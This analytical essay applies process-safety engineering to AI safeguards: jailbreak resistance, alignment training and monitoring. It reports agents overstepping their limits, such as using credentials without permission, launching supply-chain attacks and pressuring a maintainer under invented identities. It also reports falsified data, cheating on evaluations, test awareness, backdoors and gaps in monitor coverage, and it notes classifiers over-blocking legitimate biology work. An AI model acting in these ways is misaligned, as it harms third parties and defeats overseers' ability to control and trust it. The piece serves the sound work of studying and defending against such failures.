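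An average over all traffic can also hide frequent blocking of a few users' legitimate queries. If one query in 1,000 concerned legitimate work on dangerous pathogens and the classifier blocked half of those, the overall rate would still be only 0.05 per cent. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their classifiers raised refusals more for questions about chemistry. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, tested this directly on harmless tasks that resembled harmful ones. For the two setups it examined most closely, the upper confidence bounds on the share of harmless tasks blocked were 41 and 52 per cent, both above the limit of 20 per cent that the study had set. It did not test Anthropic's production classifiers.

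Blocking a request can itself reduce safety. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Shutting a valve usually leaves the tank in a safe state, but refusing a request isn't always safe, because the person asking may be trying to prevent harm.

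### Attacker effort as the yardstick

Many people who work on security would object to assigning a failure probability at all. The physics acting on a valve stays the same, but an attacker studies the safeguard, looks for its weakest point and tries again, so the inputs have no stable distribution to average over. Security engineers more often ask how much effort an attacker needs to defeat a protection. Makers of safes, for example, rate some models by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools. The rating doesn't depend on how many burglars there are, and it is useful because most burglars give up or go elsewhere.

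Some safeguards now take much longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's expert testers took 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system for requests about biological misuse and over seven hours to jailbreak the second, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

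Progress was uneven. The institute's testers often found safeguards much easier to bypass outside biology, and some recent systems could be bypassed with basic methods that were already widely available. In a public competition, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

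FAR.AI's more recent figures, from July 2026, are in money instead of hours. Its researchers built attacks from publicly documented methods and ran 1,000 randomly assembled ones and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
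|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

None of the 1,500 attacks worked on the last two models, so the same formula as before gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of attacks assembled in this way would succeed against them. The bound does not cover new kinds of attack. FAR.AI describes the test as a floor, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the accompanying minimum standard contains only defences that some developers already use. The gap between the models also matters to the safest developers' claims, because an attacker who can choose among four equally useful models can pick the one that is cheapest to break, which here cost $58.

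Knowing how much effort an attack takes isn't enough for a regulator to judge whether the risk is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in much more effort.

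Clymer and colleagues propose a way to convert the time it takes to bypass safeguards into a risk that a developer can compare with a limit. Members of a red team try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour. Account bans are awkward to include in this test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around them, and the developer adds that time to the results. Threat experts then estimate how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work, with and without the AI system. Combining these estimates gives the expected harm that the AI system adds with its safeguards in place. The result depends heavily on the experts' judgement.

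Suppose, for example, that of 50 would-be attackers a year, 40 would spend up to 10 hours trying to get past the safeguards, nine up to 50 hours, and one up to 200. If finding a bypass takes 100 hours, 49 of them give up. The safeguards have then prevented 98 per cent of the campaigns, even though they would fail against anyone willing to spend 100 hours.

This advantage can disappear quickly if somebody publishes a working bypass, because the effort then falls from 100 hours to perhaps ten minutes, which all 50 attackers have time for. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, the testers who needed only 10 minutes used a vulnerability that was already public, while those who needed over seven hours had to develop a new one. Part of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from what other people had already published. Safes have less of this weakness, because a burglar who has drilled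 through one still has to drill through the next.

The time a developer takes to repair a public bypass therefore matters as much as the time an attacker takes to find one. If 50 campaigns are spread evenly over the year, a bypass that stays open for a month would let through about four of them, and one that stays open for a day would let through 0.14 on average. Even if the developer met the demanding standard of closing a bypass within a day, one public bypass each year would still lead to successful campaigns at about 140 times the tolerated rate of one in 1,000 years.

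Clymer and colleagues try to allow for this. Their hypothetical developer keeps the red team searching after release, buys jailbreaks from black markets, retrains the classifiers every 24 hours, and restricts access if necessary. The developer also estimates how much harm could occur over the following month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and keeps that figure below the limit as well. If the estimate exceeds the limit, no amount of red-teaming is enough, and the developer has to make the model less dangerous or give fewer people access to it.

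## Can alignment training meet the requirements?

OpenAI treats alignment training as its main protection against harmful conduct by its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes monitoring as an extra layer and says there is no substitute for the model's underlying alignment. The safety function is therefore the model's trained disposition to refrain from harm.

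### From judgments to weights

OpenAI replayed tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. In one, the user asked Astra to find out why a program was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found its secret access token and used it, without the user's permission, to read Slack messages as that service.

An engineer might write a requirement that the agent must not use a credential unless the user has authorised it, and define "credential" and "authorised". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), nobody writes this requirement, and the rule exists only as a pattern in the raters' choices between answers. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the method assumes raters can recognise good performance. A rater who sees a tidy report that the notifications now work may prefer it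 without noticing how the agent achieved this. OpenAI also trained Astra on many examples of how the principles in its Model Spec apply, but the model's behaviour in cases unlike any of the examples still depends on how it generalises.

The reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, usually gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

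Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Dung and Mai list a second assumption, that the reward model represents the raters' preferences faithfully. The model has to score far more answers than people compared, so most of its scores are extrapolations.

Optimisation then exploits the errors. Suppose the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly but gives the remaining one, which is harmful, the highest score. A check of random answers would find it 99.9 per cent accurate. But a process that generated 1,000 answers and kept the one with the highest score would choose a harmful answer 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reinforcement learning is more gradual, and developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. It still pushes the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so average accuracy is a poor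 guide to the behaviour that training will produce. Something similar happens in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although training may not be the only cause.

Replacing the human raters with an AI system that applies written principles makes judgments cheaper to collect. Dung and Mai note that this works even when the developer builds the judging model and the model in training from the same starting point. A safety engineer then has reason to worry about common-cause failure, because a blind spot in the shared starting point would affect both the trained model's conduct and the judging model's assessment of it.

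Alignment training changes billions of weights, and nobody can trace any of them to a requirement such as the rule about credentials. Testers therefore have to find failure modes by observing the model's behavior.

Some failures are very hard to discover by proof testing. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. RLHF, training on harmless answers and training against attacks did not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination. A proof test would reveal such a fault only if it included the trigger. The researchers had planted the fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident.

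### AISI's two agent tests

In July 2026, AISI accidentally measured this kind of restraint while running a hacking challenge for AI agents inside a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

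Ten of the 122 runs had an incident, a rate of 8.2 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent, but the rate differed widely between models. Nine of the incidents occurred in the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent. The tenth occurred in the 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs. The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

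AISI deliberately made the test permissive. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs it also set up the task incorrectly, which led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers had relied on that training to fill the gap in the instructions, and in some runs it failed to do so.

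AISI then built a simulation of a similar situation, using other language models to simulate the internet. The agent faced a difficult hacking challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI measured how often the agent completed a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched the classifiers off. Some of the increase may reflect Astra's greater skill, because the figures count only completed attacks, but AISI also found that Astra attempted unsanctioned activity more often.

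OpenAI's system card, published 25 days earlier, reports a lower rate for AISI's evaluation. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures are hard to compare without knowing whether AISI changed the scenarios or the definition of an attack in between. The comparison within the card is more informative, since it shows that a change of wording cut the same model's rate by a factor of 30. If these rates were probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs), the model would fall short of safety integrity level (SIL) 1 under one set of instructions and reach SIL 2 under the other.

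In transcripts that AISI picked because they were likely to lead to violations, Astra considered the scope of its task in its written reasoning every time, so it did not simply overlook the limits. It often asked the user for permission (81 per cent), and sometimes (27 per cent) went ahead after receiving only automated replies, including some that it had recognised as automated. An engineer trying to understand this failure mode would still have to find out what makes the model move from asking to acting.

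### Violation rates and their denominators

OpenAI ran a wider set of tests on its two models, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, added one of its own. Together with AISI's simulation, they give these rates of misconduct:

| Test | What counts as one trial | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation | A hard hacking challenge with apparent internet access | 6.3% | 29.2% |
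| Planted shortcut | A very hard hacking problem with an easier, forbidden target nearby | 55.4% | 0% |
| Warnings | An office task in which the model meets a barrier, such as a refusal of access | 64% | 19% |
| Workplace tasks | An office task designed to invite mistakes, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Apollo's research task | A simulated study in which the model could falsify data | 36% | 0.17% |
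| Replayed employee tasks | The last turn of a past coding task, with simulated tools | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than its predecessor in five of the six tests and much worse in the sixth, AISI's. It failed between 0 and 29.2 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so it has no single failure rate. Each row covers only the situations that the test's designers chose to include. OpenAI warns that the zero for the planted shortcut covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges, and doesn't establish that Astra would respect other boundaries.

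The testers designed the situations in the first five rows to provoke misconduct. Such situations may be far less common in real use, where other protections would also be running. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often a deployed system does harm, nor are they upper limits, since an untested situation could be worse.

Only the test in the last row uses tasks from ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had each model write a new one. A monitoring model then graded the results for severity. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 level 3 flags and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4, the highest level.

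Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. That rate would put it in SIL 3 if every task were a demand. But most tasks probably give the model no reason to overstep, so the rate corresponds to an accident frequency, not a PFD. If one task in 100 gave it such a reason, the PFD would be 6.3 per cent, in SIL 1. At the measured rate, a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags daily.

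Flags are also an imperfect measure of violations. The monitor bases its grade on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from weaker detection. OpenAI treats the exercise as a signal about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

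#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has held back one model over this kind of conduct. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report on AISI's simulation, links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. Neither account gives the rate at which the model left its scope or the rate OpenAI would have accepted, and an outsider would need both to compare the decision with an engineering standard.

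TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report from early December, says that OpenAI had released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks earlier, and that AISI had tested a pre-release version. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's new tests, which measured skill, both models took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, again without their safeguards. The successor therefore has at least as much capacity to do damage if its restraint fails, but the rates in the table were measured on GPT-6 Astra. Under the rules for controlling changes, OpenAI or an outside tester would have to repeat those tests on GPT-6.2 Astra or show why the old results still apply.

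### Does reliability rise with capability?

A more capable model might make fewer mistakes of every kind, including lapses of restraint. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea at Princeton in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measured whether reliability had risen along with accuracy in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

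To measure consistency, they ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the agent's score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. They also compared the agent's actions and costs from one run to the next.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers altered the conditions by rewording instructions, changing data formats and making tools fail a fifth of the time. To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was that it had succeeded, squared the gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and subtracted the average squared gap from 1. An agent that is 90 per cent confident scores 0.99 on a task it completed and 0.19 on one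 it failed.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on 26 customer service tasks but barely on 165 general tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instructions were worded differently. Results in AISI's simulation also depended heavily on wording, although there the new wording changed what the instructions said.

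The results were better for rule-breaking, with the most recent models committing far fewer violations in the customer service tasks, where they had to check customers' identities and refuse unauthorised changes. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues kept these results out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. Their finding that reliability has lagged behind capability therefore covers consistency, robustness and predictability, and does not show that compliance with rules has lagged too.

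The study provides little evidence about rare failures. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 trials, and even 130 clean trials would only support an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the failure rate. The researchers excluded deliberate attacks and questions of values, used one set-up for each benchmark, and relied on a language model to judge violations. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all older than Astra. If accuracy keeps rising, consistency must eventually rise too, because an agent that completes every task scores 1 on both. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a developer can infer reliability from capability.

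### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because any signs of the test are part of its input. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning.

At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples and 27.7 per cent of GPT-5.5's. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6 per cent. In OpenAI's replayed employee tasks, it was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol. In the original conversations, which came from several models, it was 0.76 per cent.

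To see why this matters, let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test:

measured failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

In operation, the rate that matters is mostly the failure rate when the model does not think it is being tested. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, recognises half of its test runs, and fails in 0.17 per cent of all runs, which was Astra's rate in Apollo's research task. Its failure rate when unaware would be 0.34 per cent. A developer could tolerate an error of a factor of two. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. If it recognised 99 per cent of the runs as tests, the same measurement would imply a failure rate of 17 per cent when unaware, and running more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

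This matters most when tests find few or no failures. In a variation of its research task, Apollo explained to Astra what harm false data would do, and the model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the formula for failure-free tests, that supports a failure rate below one in 6,700 with 95 per cent confidence, which would be in SIL 3. Apollo did not draw this conclusion. It said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of how often the model recognised tests and because testing lasted only three days.

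The 29.2 per cent figure could also overstate the danger, if Astra attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that AISI's September environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the environment. But models can be wrong about what is real. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

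Older technology has had a version of the same problem. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so an inspector with access to the code could also have found it. In a language model, the same behaviour could emerge from training without anyone intending it, and no inspector can yet find it by examining the weights.

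OpenAI's replayed tasks are an attempt at the equivalent of a road test. A judging model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement does not depend on stated awareness of being tested, but it can't rule out an effect from unstated awareness.

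### What would count as assurance?

Alignment training greatly reduces everyday failures. OpenAI tested its models against prompt injection, in which a third party writes text intended to redirect an agent. Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of the attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18. In a harder outside test by Gray Swan, a security company, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Astra also took none of the shortcuts in OpenAI's hacking problems, whereas Sol had a tendency to take them that no change to a classifier or monitor would have removed.

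Developers may also get faster at fixing the failures they know about. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out alignment research, had mitigated all ten of their target failures. This is an encouraging result for the method. If the ten were a random sample of a model's failures, it would give 95 per cent confidence that the method works on at least 74 per cent of them. But somebody had already identified the target failures, and safety engineers worry about the ones nobody has identified. After its September simulation, AISI similarly called past incidents a valuable guide for tests and described finding new kinds of failure as an urgent and open problem.

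To count as assurance, the result would have to include a failure rate for each problem after the fix, compared with a target chosen beforehand. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 for all ten problems would take 30,000 trials without a failure, on cases the automated researchers had not seen. Someone would also have to check that the fixes had not made other behaviour worse and that the model was not merely recognising the tests. The assurance would apply only to the version tested.

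Someone other than the developer should also do the checking, which seems to be rare in published alignment research. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Astra's release compares well on this requirement, since AISI and Apollo both tested the model and OpenAI published unfavourable results from each.

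Some equipment, such as the fuel depot's gauge, usually works, but nobody can certify it. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process industries, lets operators credit ordinary controls of this kind with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose that a model without alignment training would take 1,000 seriously harmful actions a year, and that the developer could tolerate one. With a tenfold credit for the training, the developer would have to plan for 100 harmful actions, and the other protections could let through only one of those 100. The training might have prevented 999 of the original 1,000, but the developer could not rely on that without evidence that the model's restraint holds outside the tests.

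## Can monitoring act as a protection system?

If alignment training earns only a tenfold credit, other protections have to stop the remaining harmful actions. For AI agents, the main candidate is monitoring. Chemical plants have a similar layer, and process engineers have strict rules about when they may count it as protection.

### The chemical plant's version

A chemical plant usually has two sets of controls. The ordinary controls keep temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system does nothing until a reading crosses a danger limit, and then brings the plant to a safe state. For example, if a vessel gets too hot, the system shuts off the heating fluid. Engineers give it its own sensor, logic solver and final element so that a fault in the ordinary controls can't disable it. It must also finish within the process safety time, the interval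 between the start of the dangerous condition and the accident.

In a monitored AI system, the sensor is the record of the agent's actions, outputs or written reasoning (its "chain of thought"). The logic solver is usually another model that judges the record, and the final element is whatever stops the agent.

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards to include when they calculate risk. They take one accident scenario, estimate how often its starting event occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard that qualifies as an independent protection layer (IPL). Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by a process safety consultancy, says a safeguard must at least be effective, independent and auditable. It must also respond within the time required and achieve the PFD claimed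 for it, and some companies require that it be designed for the specific hazard. A safeguard that doesn't qualify may still prevent accidents, but engineers leave it out of the calculation. Whether a safeguard qualifies can depend on the scenario.

### Would a monitor qualify?

#### Specific to the hazard

OpenAI's monitor sorts misbehaviour into 11 categories, up from six in earlier system cards. The misbehaviour includes unauthorised transfers of sensitive data and destructive changes that the user didn't request. The monitor has a much broader task than a switch that detects a full tank, so a developer would have to show that it works for each hazard separately.

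The best signal to monitor depends on the hazard. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are obvious enough for a monitor to catch from the actions alone. But if a model deliberately did poor work on safety research, its actions could look like honest mistakes, and its reasoning might be the only evidence of intent. Outputs are the most direct evidence when the text itself is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent did, because its final report may be false.

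A monitor can also fail because it reviews too few steps at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of steps.

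#### Independent

A protection layer has to work regardless of what started the accident. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs*, a manual for its plant software, gives the example of a low-level alarm on a separator vessel. The alarm qualifies as independent because it has its own connections to the vessel and its own hardware, so it still works if the level controller fails.

Action logs can come close to this standard if a separate computer records every command the agent sends. Written reasoning can't, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning gets all its input from the model it is supposed to guard against. An agent's report on its own work has the same problem. If the monitor is a language model too, it may also share weaknesses with the model it watches.

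Primatech's list includes access security, which means preventing unauthorised changes to the protection layer. This matters more for an AI agent than for a tank, because an agent may be able to change its own monitoring. OpenAI gives disabling monitoring systems as an example of level 3 misconduct, so it evidently considers this possible. An agent with administrator rights over its own logs would fail the independence test even if it never used those rights.

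#### In time to prevent harm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out response times for internal research. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Harmful conduct could therefore continue for an hour even if OpenAI met both time limits.

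An hour's delay may be short enough for some hazards. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. But an hour is far too long for a command that deletes a database in a second.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that a flagged process "is immediately halted" if staff can't clear it within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording is weaker, because it only expects staff to act. The final element in this loop is a person, with a person's failure rate.

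The version for customers can pause or end a conversation without waiting for staff. But it runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action until it has been checked, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Two of OpenAI's other safeguards do block or pause a model's output. In Codex, its coding agent, a second model can review certain commands and block them before they run. For some high-risk uses, when a detector suspects that an answer is becoming harmful, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check finishes. These safeguards work more like a plant's automatic shutdown. Checking every action would slow an agent down, so a developer might reserve such checks for irreversible actions.

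#### Auditable

An auditor must be able to confirm that a protection layer was working and would have prevented the accident. OpenAI has promised some customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, which gives someone outside OpenAI a record of what the monitor caught, but neither arrangement produces a record of what the monitor missed.

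### Ten million actions

A dependable layer needs a low probability of failure on demand (PFD), and a monitor's PFD depends partly on how many false alarms people can handle. Suppose agents take ten million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
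|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours, or about 100 working days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of its assumed value. Harmful actions are so rare that even a monitor that is excellent by ordinary standards could produce almost nothing but false alarms.

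OpenAI's experience is consistent with this. It reserves level 4, the highest severity, for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from artificial cases used to check the monitor, every level 4 alarm so far has been false. Lower thresholds produce far more flags to review. In the replayed employee tasks, the monitor flagged 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, over 200 times the rate of serious flags.

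Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by checking in stages. OpenAI's internal system starts with detectors that need little computing power and read the model's internal activity at every token. It then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use progressively more. If a second stage had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about ten, and nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. However, both stages would have to flag a harmful action to catch it, so the share missed would rise from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

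#### From detection to a PFD

Taken alone, 95 per cent detection gives a PFD of 0.05, in the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 1. But the safety function is to stop the harm, so the monitor also has to cover the action in question, and something has to stop the agent in time:

PFD = 1 − (share of demands monitored × share detected × share stopped in time)

Here are some invented cases:

| Monitored | Detected | Stopped in time | PFD | Range |
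|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 0.145 | Worse than SIL 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 0.23 | Worse than SIL 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.007 | SIL 2 |

Monitoring can let through fewer than one harmful action in 100 only if all three shares are above 99 per cent, so a better detector can't make up for a gap in coverage.

OpenAI has been closing such gaps. Before August 2026 it concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and didn't monitor all training and use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every internal use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

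Its goal for customers is similar, to monitor all of Astra's tool use. The system excludes one older programming interface, through which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through another interface can't be linked into a conversation. The monitor can still raise an alert about these requests, but it has no access to the whole sequence and can't pause it automatically. These requests therefore have a sensor and logic solver but no automatic final element.

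The calculation may be too pessimistic about long tasks. If a harmful plan takes five steps and the monitor has an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting each, it will detect at least one 97 per cent of the time. A slow theft of data might therefore be easier to stop than a single bad command. But the chances are rarely independent. If the monitor misses the first step because it misinterprets what the agent is doing, it will probably miss the next four for the same reason.

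### The credit for answering an alarm

Plants also have alarms that a person must answer. Engineers can count the operator's response as a protection layer if it meets set criteria for effectiveness, according to *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on a forum for automation engineers. In GE's example, the low-level alarm has to be available at least 90 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. Many such alarms run on the plant's ordinary control system, which engineers can also credit with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

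A plant alarm answered by a trained operator gets credit for stopping about nine in ten accidents. The operator typically sees a specific warning, such as a low level in a named vessel, and has instructions for responding to it. Someone reviewing an AI agent may have to read a long record of unfamiliar work and judge whether the user would have approved, after a thousand false alarms in a row. Giving that reviewer more credit than the plant operator would be hard to justify, and a developer would need evidence to give even the same credit.

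Engineers also consider who responds to an alarm. Primatech notes that if an operator's mistake starts the event, a safeguard that needs the same operator to act can't count as independent. In some of OpenAI's products, the user can read why the monitor stopped the agent and decide whether to let it continue. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but if the user's careless instructions caused the problem, the decision falls to the person who made the original mistake.

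### Hidden failures and proof tests

A protection layer can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed, as the switch at Buncefield did. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls such failures hidden and contrasts them with evident ones, such as a flat tyre on a moving car.

Proof tests limit how long such a failure can last. If a hidden failure is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, it lasts half the interval on average. For small values this gives:

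PFD ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

A valve that sticks once in 50 years has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 if staff test it every year, and about 0.0008 if they test it every month. These figures assume that the test reveals every fault and that staff repair it immediately.

Monitors can fail in the same way. A broken log feed, an expired password or a change of file format could leave a monitor with nothing to read, so it would raise no alarms. AISI found a similar problem when it tested Astra. Outside users see only summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. A fail-safe design would raise an alarm whenever a summary was missing.

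Suppose a monitor's log feed breaks unnoticed twice a year. With monthly tests, this fault alone would contribute about 0.08 to the PFD, most of the allowance for SIL 1. Daily tests would reduce the contribution to 0.003. Software has an advantage because a developer can test a monitor every hour without shutting anything down.

#### Testing the whole loop

The test has to cover the complete loop. The Petro Solutions, a site for process engineers, says that functional tests must confirm that the sensor, logic solver and final element all work, and that auditors should record the condition they found the layer in. If staff clean a sticky valve before testing it, the test can't show whether the valve would have closed before the cleaning.

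A developer could proof-test a monitor by inserting a staged harmful task into the ordinary stream of work, in an environment where it can do no damage, without warning the people on duty. The test passes only if the record reaches the monitor, the monitor flags it, the alert reaches someone who can act, and the agent stops before the staged harm would have occurred. The developer records any failure before fixing it. If the staged tasks resembled real ones, the formula for failure-free tests implies that 30 passes in a row would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, and 300 would support one below 0.01.

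OpenAI has published partial versions of this. It uses artificial cases to check that the monitor can recognise level 4 behaviour. Before restoring access to its long-running model, it also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It acknowledged that the model didn't always repeat its earlier conduct. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

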